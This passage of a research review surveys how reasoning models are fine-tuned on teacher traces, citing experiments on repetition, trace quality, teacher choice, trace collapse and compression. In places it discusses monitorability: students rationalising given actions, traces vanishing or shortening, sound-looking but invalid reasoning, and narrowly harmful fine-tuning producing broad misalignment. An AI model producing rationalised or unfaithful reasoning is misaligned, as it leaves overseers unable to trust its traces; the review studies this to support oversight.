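The first two students processed the same number of examples, but the one trained on an eighth as many distinct problems did much better. The third did better still, which the researchers attribute to its more varied data. However, it also processed eight times as many examples in total, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

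*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in an independent experiment. Each run updated Olmo3-7B 51,200 times, with one trace per update. A single pass over 51,200 traces gave an average score of 17% on GPQA and two years of AIME, while 32 passes over 1,600 traces gave 39%. The model trained on a single pass finished 24% of its answers before the cut-off, and the model trained on 32 passes finished 89%. An unfinished answer scores nothing, so much of the benefit of repetition may come from learning to end a trace.

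Token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training traces that the student would have picked as its first choice, can help a developer decide when to stop training. For Olmo3-7B it was 76% after one pass, 98% after 16 and 100% after 32, and test scores levelled off at about the same point. Smaller students memorise sooner and then get worse. Qwen3-4B's test score peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and had fallen to 12.4% after 128. Loss on held-out examples, whose rise is the usual sign of overfitting, began to rise while test scores were still improving, so a developer who relied on it would have stopped too soon.

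Hou and colleagues had found the reverse outside mathematics, where training on more distinct traces worked better than training repeatedly on a smaller set. The two findings would be consistent if a student model needed several passes to learn to complete a long trace and benefited from variety after that, but nobody has tested this directly.

Training repeatedly on a small set of traces is attractive to someone who chose imitation for safety, because a small team could read 1,600 traces in full but not a million. The team would have to read carefully, because a student that memorises its training set will memorise any bad traces in it too.

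### What the examples have to contain

Ren and colleagues then kept the training schedule fixed and changed the data. In one version, they deleted the exploratory traces and left only the short solutions. In another, they took solutions to the same problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. These solutions are mostly short and sometimes skip steps. In a third, they replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

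| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Verified solutions with traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without traces | 17.0% | 40.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Lower-quality solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| Countdown traces | 41.7% | 43.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

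Nearly all the improvement on AIME came from the traces. Training on the short solutions alone added about two points, though it made the student slightly better at following instructions. Training on the lower-quality solutions cut the programming score almost in half, and further training recovered little or none of the loss. Earlier studies of SFT often used this collection, including the one by Wu and colleagues, so some of the weakness they fixed by reweighting may have come from the solutions.

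A Qwen model wrote the better of the two sets of short solutions, so their style, as well as their quality, may have suited a Qwen student. But a shared model family can't be the whole explanation, because InternLM2.5-20B also did better with the Qwen-written solutions, scoring 17.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 3.9% with the others.

The most surprising result is that training on Countdown traces raised Qwen3-14B's AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%. Given 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, a trace might try 25 × 3 − 7 and get 68, try 25 + 7 + 3 and get 35, and then find 3 × 7 + 25. No AIME problem looks like this, and the game involves no geometry or number theory. The student presumably knew the mathematics already and learned from the game how to search, check and backtrack.

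A student model without prior mathematical knowledge gains little from training on traces of the Countdown game. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but starts much weaker at mathematics. Training on Countdown traces raised its AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%, while training on real mathematics traces raised it to 16.7%.

### Traces that explore and traces that deduce

Some correct traces are better training data than others. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems to two teachers of similar ability, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and kept only traces with correct answers. They trained four students on each teacher's traces and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems.

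| Student | Average after DeepSeek-R1's traces | Average after gpt-oss-120b's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Every student did better with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, even though gpt-oss-120b's traces were harder to fit. The training loss settled at about 0.6 per token for gpt-oss-120b and between 0.2 and 0.3 for DeepSeek-R1. Neither training for up to three times as many steps nor tripling the maximum answer length closed the gap in scores.

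The lower loss was misleading because it reflected the larger share of routine text in DeepSeek-R1's traces. Most tokens in a trace are routine, such as the digits of a sum, and a trained student predicts them almost perfectly. The loss is concentrated in words where the reasoning can change direction, like "thus" or "perhaps", and on those words it was similar for the two teachers. If such words have a loss of about 1.5 and the rest about 0.1, the average is 0.24 when they make up a tenth of the trace and 0.57 when they make up a third. A developer who picks the teacher with the lowest training loss may therefore be picking the one whose traces contain the most routine text.

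To compare the traces, the researchers had another model label each step. DeepSeek-R1 proposed a new idea in 33.3% of its steps and deduced something from the current idea in 62.0%. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 22.5% and 74.6%. After proposing an idea, DeepSeek-R1 immediately proposed another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-120b. The students learned these patterns, and those trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces sometimes returned to dead ends they had already explored.

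Two interventions support this account. Deleting a random tenth of the steps from every trace clearly hurt students of gpt-oss-120b but made little difference to students of DeepSeek-R1, and sometimes helped them, which is expected if many of DeepSeek-R1's steps did not lead to the answer. Li and colleagues also ranked DeepSeek-R1's traces by the share of steps containing words like "perhaps", "another" and "alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the lowest share raised its average from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the half with the highest share lowered it to 56.2%. Dropping the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so length is a poor measure of aimless branching.

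This is consistent with the Countdown result, because Countdown traces also include rejected ideas, but each idea is worked out before the next one starts. All five of Li's tests were in mathematics, so the experiment shows which traces help with new mathematics problems, but not whether the same traces help most in new subjects.

*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* also found evidence of padding in the middle of traces. It removed a stretch from the middle of each trace, about 20% of all tokens. After training on 100,000 of these shortened traces, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 67.5% on three tests, a small improvement over the 65.8% it averaged after training on the complete ones. Keeping only the beginning gave 62.2%, and keeping only the end gave 59.9%. Removing the middle does leave a gap in the argument that a human reader would notice.

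How a developer shortens traces matters. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a web-browsing agent completed 41.5% of its tasks when trained on full traces and 33.6% when trained on none. The researchers also tried cutting off each passage of reasoning at a fixed number of characters, often mid-thought, and suggest that this may be worse than having no reasoning because the student learns to break off too. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* avoided this problem by cutting at paragraph breaks and always keeping the conclusion.

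### How strong the student has to be

Even with good traces and enough training, imitation fails if the student model is too weak. Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 with the standard recipe. Each cell shows the value before and after training.

| Student | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per AIME answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 5.7% → 5.0% | 9.1% → 7.0% | 14.3% → 9.4% | 7,100 → 29,900 |
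| 4B | 11.0% → 30.7% | 20.6% → 24.4% | 14.6% → 37.9% | 3,800 → 23,200 |
| 8B | 12.0% → 47.7% | 29.1% → 31.0% | 37.5% → 48.5% | 4,600 → 19,200 |
| 14B | 14.7% → 66.0% | 37.5% → 55.1% | 41.8% → 63.3% | 3,900 → 16,900 |

After training, the smallest student model wrote four times as much but solved no more problems than before. On one number-theory question, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. Its MMLU-Pro score did improve, from 22.0% to 33.7%.

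The researchers compared the 1.7B and 14B students by measuring the probability each assigned to every token in the same 11 long training traces. The 14B student's biggest advantage was on words like "therefore", "alternatively", "wait" and "check", which mark where the reasoning reaches a conclusion or changes course. This suggests that the 1.7B student could follow a calculation reasonably well but was much worse at predicting when to abandon one.

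For a student this small, short solutions without traces worked better. Training on them raised the 1.7B model's scores from 14.3% to 27.1% on GPQA and from 35.0% to 40.6% on IFEval, and its answers stayed short. Parameter count is only a rough guide to which students are too weak, as InternLM2.5-20B's results on Countdown showed. All of these experiments used dense models of at most 27 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about frontier models.

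### Picking a teacher

The strongest available model is often not the best teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students, and teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 was a poor match for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while a 4-billion-parameter teacher could be too weak for a 14-billion-parameter student. The researchers found no simple rule for choosing a teacher by size or model family.

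They also report that GPT-OSS teachers, whose style is unlike that of most open models, often gave worse results. But Li and colleagues found gpt-oss-120b better for every student they tried, perhaps because their students had half a million traces in which to get used to an unfamiliar style. Generalising from either result to a new student without a trial run would be unwise.

A weak teacher limits the student's performance, even with more data. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on traces from Qwen3-0.6B and from Qwen3-8B. Quadrupling the number of updates raised the best average score from 26.1% to 35.5% with the larger teacher, but lowered it from 21.6% to 20.8% with the smaller one.

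A strong teacher's full reasoning may also be unavailable to the student, because some commercial models show only a summary. In the web-agent study, a student trained on traces from Gemini 3 Pro scored 41.5% when the teacher used a reduced thinking setting and 24.4% when it used a high one. The high setting did not produce longer visible traces. The researchers think the extra reasoning was hidden, leaving the visible traces less detailed.

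Two methods are meant to narrow the choice of teacher before full training. In one, *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each candidate teacher rephrase the same sample of problems, then measures how improbable the wording is under the student model. The teachers whose rephrasings were most probable produced the best students in its experiments. This measure is narrower than the loss on whole traces, which would have led to the wrong choice of teacher in Li's comparison.

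*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests whether an individual trace is useful to a particular student. It shows the student the first part of a correct trace and has it finish the problem, then repeats this with more or less of the trace revealed. If the student still fails after seeing much of the trace, the trace is of little use to that student, even though it is correct. This test comes closer to what a developer wants to know than any measure of style, but it requires full traces that have already been generated.

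### When another model's traces do damage

So far the students have mostly been base models, which have no settled way of reasoning to lose, but a model that already reasons well can get worse when it imitates traces. *Weasel* (2026), a method for training web agents, reports that traces from a different source can destabilise training and leave a reasoning model below its starting point. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports the same problem. The initial explanations were weak teacher responses, prompts that were too easy, and leaked test questions, but the paper concludes after a long investigation that the main cause was training on text the student had not written.

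Students thoroughly adopt the style of their training data. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B backtracked 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens before SFT and 0.27 times after. The traces it was trained on, written by another model, Kimi K3, contained 0.23 backtracks per 1,000 tokens.

Even ordinary chat data can make a student worse at mathematics. Students trained on another model's answers to everyday questions mostly kept their scores for following instructions and for MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, but some became much worse at competition mathematics, especially on the hardest problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference.

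Experiments have tested several explanations:

- The student may be copying a weaker teacher's level of ability. This can't be the whole story, because Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than they were.
- Text that the student finds improbable may throw its parameters off course. But improbability predicted the damage only weakly, and lists of three-digit numbers, which were more improbable still, did less harm.
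- Training may act like random noise in the parameters. Noise would do harm everywhere, yet a student trained with two labelled modes lost ability in one and kept it in the other.
- The student may be trying to reason in a style that it handles badly. This fits the evidence best. Starting the student's answer with a little of its old writing brought much of its ability back, and training only on final answers, with reasoning switched off, did less damage.

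The best evidence for the last explanation is how easily the damage reverses. A small amount of training on chat answers that the student had written before it was trained on the teacher's output usually restored most of its performance. A few answers unrelated to the tests could not have taught it competition mathematics, so the ability must have survived, and the student needed only to return to a style in which it could use that ability. Recovery was less complete for some models. When training had changed all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, brief retraining restored only part of the lost performance, and reward training was an unreliable substitute.

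This may also explain the dip in Ren's experiments. Early in training, a student has moved away from its old way of answering but has not yet mastered the new one. Training on enough good traces can teach it the new way, while brief retraining on its own text restores the old one. If so, small amounts of foreign data are the riskiest, because they disturb the old style without establishing another. No experiment has compared the two cases directly.

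The damage is likely to grow with the length of the reasoning. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) argues that small differences in style accumulate over a long trace, which makes style another source of the compounding mistakes described earlier. Single-letter answers were hardly affected, which fits this explanation.

Several methods avoid the mismatch by putting the lesson in the student's own words:

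- *Weasel* keeps the expert's actions and asks the student to write a plausible reason for each one before training on both.
- *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* has the teacher and student take turns writing each response, so that the teacher supplies the substance and the student most of the style.
- *TraceForge* (2026) trains a separate model to write traces in the style of the student's family, with a critic that learns to tell them from real ones.

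*Hint Tuning* (2026) found that a model learned more from its own traces than from those of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Having a student write reasons for actions it was given has a drawback for anyone who intends to monitor the result, because the student is practising rationalisation, much as Cetin's teacher did.

### When the student stops reasoning

Many companies fine-tune a reasoning model on questions and answers without reasoning traces, because that is the data they have. The model may then stop writing traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) defines this failure as a progressive loss of complete, non-empty traces during fine-tuning, whether or not the answers stay correct.

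When an SFT example has no reasoning trace, the training software has to put something in its place. A common choice is an empty block, which is an opening marker followed immediately by a closing one. If the model gives a probability of 0.01 to closing the block immediately, that token adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss, far more than a typical token. Training can therefore reduce the loss quickly by making the model skip its reasoning on every question.

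The researchers fine-tuned four open reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no trace. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B produced no valid traces on chemistry questions, while their accuracy on those questions rose to between 50% and 57%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have considered the training a success, even though it left no valid traces for monitoring the models on these questions.

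The failure also spread to school mathematics, which was not in the training data. Qwen3-8B got 80% of those problems right overall but wrote a valid trace for only 60% of them. It got 98% right when it wrote a valid trace, so it must have solved only about half of the rest. The model could still reason well when it did reason, though it may also have skipped its trace more often on problems it found hard.

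Twist and colleagues recommend sorting every output into one of four groups:

- *valid*: the trace is complete, has some content, and is separate from the answer;
- *empty*: the markers are there with nothing between them;
- *missing*: no trace can be found;
- *truncated*: the trace starts but never properly ends.

The developer then reports the share of outputs in each group, overall accuracy, and accuracy among the valid outputs alone. If the share of valid traces falls but accuracy among them does not, the model has stopped reasoning rather than become worse at it. These measures do not show whether a trace is correct or faithful. They take little enough computation to run throughout training, as the researchers did every 100 updates.

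The simplest remedy is to leave the empty block in the training text but exclude it from the loss, so the model is not trained to skip its reasoning. With this change, Llama-R1-8B still produced valid traces on 62% of chemistry questions, compared with none under its default format, which omits the block's markers. Including the empty block with no other change gave 71% in that model, but Qwen3-8B did better on school mathematics without the markers. The default format was often the wrong one, so a developer should try training both with and without the markers.

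Adding traces from a teacher does not always solve the problem either. With traces from GPT-5-mini, Llama-R1-8B wrote valid traces nearly every time, but Olmo-3-7B did so on only 22% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 69% when the researchers excluded the empty block from the loss. Most of Olmo-3-7B's failures were traces that broke off before the length limit.

### Settings, symptoms and remedies

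| Setting | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few passes | Scores outside the training subject fall, and answers are very long or unfinished | Continue for several more passes, and check that answers get shorter |
| Learning rate too high for too long | Scores fall in every subject, and answers lengthen again | Reduce the rate over the run, or go back to an earlier checkpoint |
| Too many passes for a small student | Token accuracy nears 100% while test scores fall | Stop when token accuracy levels off |
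| Poor solutions | Programming and instruction following fall and do not recover | Replace the solutions before changing anything else |
| Traces that branch aimlessly | The student jumps between ideas and returns to dead ends | Drop the traces with the most branching words, and keep the long ones |
| Student too weak | Traces grow long and repetitive with little gain | Use a stronger student, or short solutions without traces |
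| Teacher that hides its reasoning | A strong teacher produces a weak student | Choose a teacher whose full trace is visible |
| Unfamiliar teacher style | Long problems suffer while multiple-choice scores hold | Retrain briefly on the student's earlier answers, or have it put the traces in its own words |
| Data without traces | Valid traces disappear while accuracy holds or rises | Exclude the empty block from the loss, and track the share of valid traces |

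## Writing traces people can read, and what it costs in accuracy

Besides choosing a teacher, a set of problems and a training schedule, a developer has to decide what text the student will copy. The student can copy the teacher's own trace, or another model can shorten or summarise that trace or explain the answer afterwards. For some problems, a program can write the trace. The table shows what each format might look like for 17 × 6.

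| Format | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The teacher, while solving the problem | "Hmm, 20 × 6 = 120 and 3 × 6 = 18, so 102. Wait, let me check. 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42. Yes, 102." |
| Compressed trace | A model that rewrites the raw trace | "20 × 6 − 3 × 6 = 102. Check: 60 + 42 = 102." |
| Summary | A model that condenses the raw trace | "Rounded 17 up to 20, subtracted the excess, then checked." |
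| Explanation written afterwards | A model that already knows the answer | "17 is 10 + 7, so 17 × 6 = 60 + 42 = 102." |
| Algorithmic trace | A program | "a = 10 × 6 = 60; b = 7 × 6 = 42; a + b = 102" |

The explanation is the easiest to follow, but it presents the teacher's check as the method the teacher used. Making a trace more readable can make it a less accurate record of how the teacher got its answer.

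### Readable traces and accurate students

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four trace formats on CoTemp QA, a set of questions that give the model a list of dated facts and ask which held at the same time as some other event. The first format was DeepSeek-R1's own traces for the training questions it answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second and third, which were a summary of each trace in under 100 words and a separate explanation of the answer. For the fourth, a program picked out the relevant facts, so those traces were correct by construction.

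They trained four students on each format: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The raw DeepSeek-R1 traces produced the most accurate student for every model except Qwen3-8B. The algorithmic traces did worse than the summaries and explanations, ranking lowest along with a set of deliberately incorrect traces.

The researchers also showed the traces to 25 participants for each format. Each participant read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

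| Rating | Raw traces | Summaries | Explanations | Algorithmic traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The reasoning had no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning was consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

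The traces most useful for training got the worst ratings from readers, and the traces readers found clearest were among the least useful. The raw traces still scored above the midpoint for being easy to follow, which suggests people found them tiring rather than incomprehensible. The study labels the second and third ratings "faithfulness", but they measure legibility, because a participant who sees only a trace can't tell whether it reflects what the model computed.

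The readable formats also contained less reasoning to imitate, because the summaries had a strict word limit and the algorithmic traces did little more than quote the relevant facts. The result therefore does not show that readability itself harms a student. Separating the two effects requires experiments that deliberately vary length, or that change the style but keep the content the same.

### The cost of compression

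*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) varied trace length on a much larger scale. Two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each produced about 283,000 traces with correct answers, mostly to mathematics, science and medical questions. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, then rewrote every trace, with instructions to keep the essential logical steps, the key insights and the answer. The rewritten traces averaged between 9% and 21% of their original length, depending on the teacher and the model that rewrote them.

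The table gives average accuracy after one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. In each cell, the first figure is for raw traces, the second for Llama's compressed traces and the third for Ministral's.

| Student | Teacher: Qwen3.5-397B | Teacher: gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% / 48.1% / 50.0% | 57.7% / 51.9% / 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% / 66.5% / 65.2% | 75.4% / 66.9% / 67.1% |
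| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% / 83.4% / 81.7% | 86.6% / 83.0% / 81.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% / 76.9% / 75.4% | 84.4% / 77.6% / 76.7% |

Students trained on raw traces were more accurate than those trained on compressed traces in all eight cases, and in six more where the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters (a method called LoRA). Compression lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 8.5 points, but it also cut training time by a factor of 2 to 7.6 and made the students' answers 3 to 19 times shorter.

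Griot and colleagues report that compressed traces preserve up to 96% of the accuracy that raw traces give. That figure overstates how much of the traces' benefit survives compression, because a student can answer many of these questions without training on traces. With LoRA and the Qwen teacher, Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.2% after training on raw traces, 83.0% after Llama's compressed ones and 78.1% after answers alone. Raw traces thus added 8.1 points over answers alone, and compressed traces added 4.9, or about 60% as much. The same calculation gives 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 84% for the 0.8B student.

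Two features of the design could bias the comparison in opposite directions. Every student made a single pass over its data, so students trained on compressed traces saw only 12% to 30% as many tokens as those trained on raw traces, and might have gained from further passes. The raw-trace students reached the 8,192-token limit on up to 15% of questions, and a higher limit would probably have helped them.

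Rewriting the traces at least works better than truncating them. When the researchers cut each raw trace to the length of Ministral's version, the smaller students usually did worse than with the rewritten text. The gap was smaller for larger students, but those trained on truncated traces wrote longer answers.

Compression matters to anyone who plans to read the training data. Llama's versions of the Qwen traces average about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. A team could read 1,600 of them in about 19 hours, while the originals would take perhaps seven times as long. But the team would be checking a compressed version of the reasoning, and a compressor that keeps only "essential" steps may leave out a remark that reveals misconduct.

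OpenAI has a commercial and a security interest in the same comparison, since anyone who can see its models' reasoning can train on it. In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI argues for protecting exact reasoning traces. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the company trained student models on coding and defensive security work, using SFT followed by a little reward training. Students that copied exact traces outperformed those that copied high-level summaries.

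More reward training might close that gap. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that training on data easily obtained from current commercial models, followed by reward training, improved reasoning as much as extracting the full hidden traces did. The format probably matters most to developers who plan to stop after imitation.

### Rewriting without shortening

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents PART, a method intended to make reasoning traces bad for training while keeping them good for people. PART removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the working that supports it.

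In a survey of 31 people, most judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than summaries. But training on the rewritten traces lowered a 32-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 from 54.2% to 46.9%, and students of other sizes also got worse at mathematics, programming and science. So a trace can keep nearly all its information and its appeal to human readers but still become less useful as training data.

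The reordering could lower accuracy because the student can no longer use the trace as working memory. A person can easily follow "17 × 6 = 102, because 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42", but a student that learns to write in this order has to produce 102 before it has written any of the intermediate steps.

The effect of removing self-talk is less clear. Ding and colleagues argue that such words have an outsized influence on training because students assign them a low probability. But in the comparison of teachers described earlier, Li and colleagues got a better student by dropping the traces with the most words like "perhaps" and "alternatively". Their method did not edit the traces it kept, whereas PART edits every trace, and a word such as "wait" may be useful where the reasoning does change direction. A developer who wants tidier traces should at least keep the working before the conclusion.

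### Leaving the student to reason in its own words

All these formats are based on the assumption that the student has to copy some reasoning. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, dropped that assumption for students that can already reason but lack experience as agents. They tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B on SWE-bench Verified and, mainly, on AppWorld, in which an agent carries out requests by writing code that operates everyday apps, such as a music player or a payment service.

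The researchers compared three kinds of training text. In the first, the student copied the teacher's trace and action at each turn. In the second, the reasoning block was empty and the student copied only the action. The third added a summary of the teacher's reasoning, at most two sentences long, between the empty block and the action. The loss excluded the empty block, so the student did not learn to skip its reasoning, and at test time every student reasoned before it acted. The teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, supplied 270 attempts at AppWorld tasks and 250 at software repair, and the researchers kept both the failed and the successful attempts.

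| Training text | Qwen3-4B, AppWorld | Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | Qwen3-4B, SWE-bench | Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.3% | 11.5% | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Traces and actions | 29.2% | 27.8% | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Actions only | 17.9% | 25.4% | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Actions and summaries | 34.5% | 29.8% | 15.1% | 21.7% |

Students trained on actions alone learned a good deal, and those trained on actions and summaries matched or outperformed students trained on full traces. The advantage over full traces is statistically significant only for Qwen3-4B on SWE-bench, so the safest reading is that summaries worked as well as full traces here.

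That looks inconsistent with *Compress-Distill*, where shorter text always did worse. Part of the explanation is where the summary goes. When Kopiczko and colleagues put the same summaries inside the reasoning block, Qwen3-4B's AppWorld score fell from 34.5% to 23.4%, below the 29.2% it reached with full traces. Inside the block, a summary is a poor example of how to think. Another difference is that several of the students in *Compress-Distill* were base models that still had to learn to reason, while Qwen3-4B already could and mainly needed to learn what to do.

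The summaries helped because of their content. When the researchers shuffled them so that each action was paired with a summary of a different step, the AppWorld score dropped to about 23%. With explanations that a model wrote from the task and the action, without seeing the teacher's reasoning, the score was 29.0%. A small model with no reasoning mode wrote summaries at least as useful as the teacher's own, using about 1% of the compute.

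A developer could easily get two details of the recipe wrong. Agents often add a sentence of commentary around each action, which the researchers deleted. When they left it in, the student trained on actions alone scored 4.6%, worse than before training. They also mixed in some of the student's own earlier answers and penalised drift from its original predictions on them. This protected the student's other skills when the answers came from mathematics and chat, but erased most of what it had learned when they came from AppWorld itself.

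### What its own style means for a monitor

The action-only and summary recipes put none of the teacher's text in the reasoning block, so unlike SFT on full traces, they put no direct pressure on the student's reasoning. The next table shows what Qwen3-4B wrote in that block on AppWorld.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Median trace, all turns | Median trace, first turn | Early traces containing "Wait" |
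|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 541 tokens | 4,739 tokens | 98% |
| Trained on traces and actions | 70 tokens | about 190 tokens | 5% |
| Trained on actions only | 219 tokens | 4,601 tokens | 90% |
| Trained on actions and summaries | 49 tokens | about 1,000 to 2,400 tokens | 77% |

The student that copied traces adopted the teacher's style almost completely. It opened 85% of its early traces with "The user", as the teacher tended to, while the starting model never did. The other two students kept their old wording and most often opened with "Okay", so a monitor that had worked on the starting model would at least be applied to traces in a similar style.

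The traces kept their familiar wording, but training on actions and summaries cut the median trace length by a factor of eleven, even though the training data contained no examples of shorter traces. Training on outputs can therefore change traces under imitation, as it can under reward training. For most turns after the first, a monitor now has about 50 tokens of reasoning to read.

Those traces still affect what the student does. When the researchers switched off reasoning in the 32B student trained on summaries, its SWE-bench score fell from 21.7% to 5.1%. The drop is somewhat reassuring for anyone who hopes to learn from the trace, but it doesn't show whether the trace gives the real reason for an action. A student that learned what to do from examples, without the teacher's reasoning, may fill its trace with plausible reasons for a choice it would have made anyway. Kopiczko and colleagues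 measured the length and wording of traces but did not test whether a monitor could detect misconduct in them.

Training on actions can transfer bad habits as well as skills. The researchers took the idea partly from earlier safety work by Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned a reasoning model on narrowly harmful examples with its reasoning switched off. When they switched the reasoning back on, the model was broadly misaligned. Developers who train on actions therefore have to screen them as carefully as they would have screened the traces.

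### Whether the content has to be right

If students can do without the teacher's reasoning, the content of a trace may not matter much. Bhambri and colleagues cite *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models can do better after training on traces with wrong reasoning, as long as the final answers are right.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested this on problems where a program could check every step. The problems came from iGSM, which generates school-level word problems about invented quantities, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh. Each quantity depends on others, and some stated facts are irrelevant. They trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems needing up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems needing up to 23.

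The researchers corrupted the training traces in two ways. For one model, they paired each problem with a trace from a different problem. For others, they randomly shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the rest unchanged. The table gives the share of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
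|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None, answers only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model that learned from other problems' traces never wrote a valid trace, yet got 82% of the familiar problems right. A model with no traces did better (last row), so most of those problems were easy enough to solve without written reasoning, and the 82% doesn't show that the content of traces is irrelevant. On the long problems, where reasoning helps, irrelevant traces did not help.

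A model trained on lightly scrambled traces copied the scrambling, so none of its traces passed the checker. It was still as accurate as the model trained on correct traces. However, the scrambled part kept all the right names and numbers, and the other sentences were intact. Accuracy fell as the scrambling got heavier. The content of a trace matters for hard problems, but a student model can use content that no person could follow.

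More troublingly, the same study found that a model trained on clean, readable traces can still produce invalid ones. The first model in the table was trained only on valid traces, each containing exactly the steps the question required, and was not rewarded for making its traces look good. Among its correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% on the hardest problems.

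About half of the invalid traces on the hardest problems contained visible faults, such as sentences that did not parse. The faults in the other half could be seen only by comparing the trace with the problem. Usually a step had used the wrong quantity. If a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, a step that adds the manatees instead of the glands still reaches the right total because both numbers are 21.

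Brevity was also an imitated habit. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity, needed or not, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. When they changed the question at the end of familiar problems, the original model sometimes kept computing towards the old question, so its apparent skill at choosing relevant steps came partly from how the training questions were posed.

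These models are tiny and the checker is strict, so the percentages can't be applied to frontier models. An invalid trace also doesn't prove unfaithfulness, because the model may have computed the answer properly and described it badly. But there is still a risk, including for frontier models, that a student trained only on sound, readable traces will keep producing text that looks sound when it no longer is. This is most likely on unfamiliar problems, where a developer would most want to rely on the trace.

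### Traces a weaker model can follow

In practice, another model does much of the reading, and it is often smaller and cheaper than the model being checked. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how much a strong model's trace helps a weak model. They gave the weak model a problem and the first few steps of a correct trace, asked it to finish, and repeated this with more of the trace each time. The trace's *transfer utility* is the weak model's average success rate over all the lengths. If the weak model succeeds 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% of the time after seeing a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of a trace, the transfer utility is 55%.

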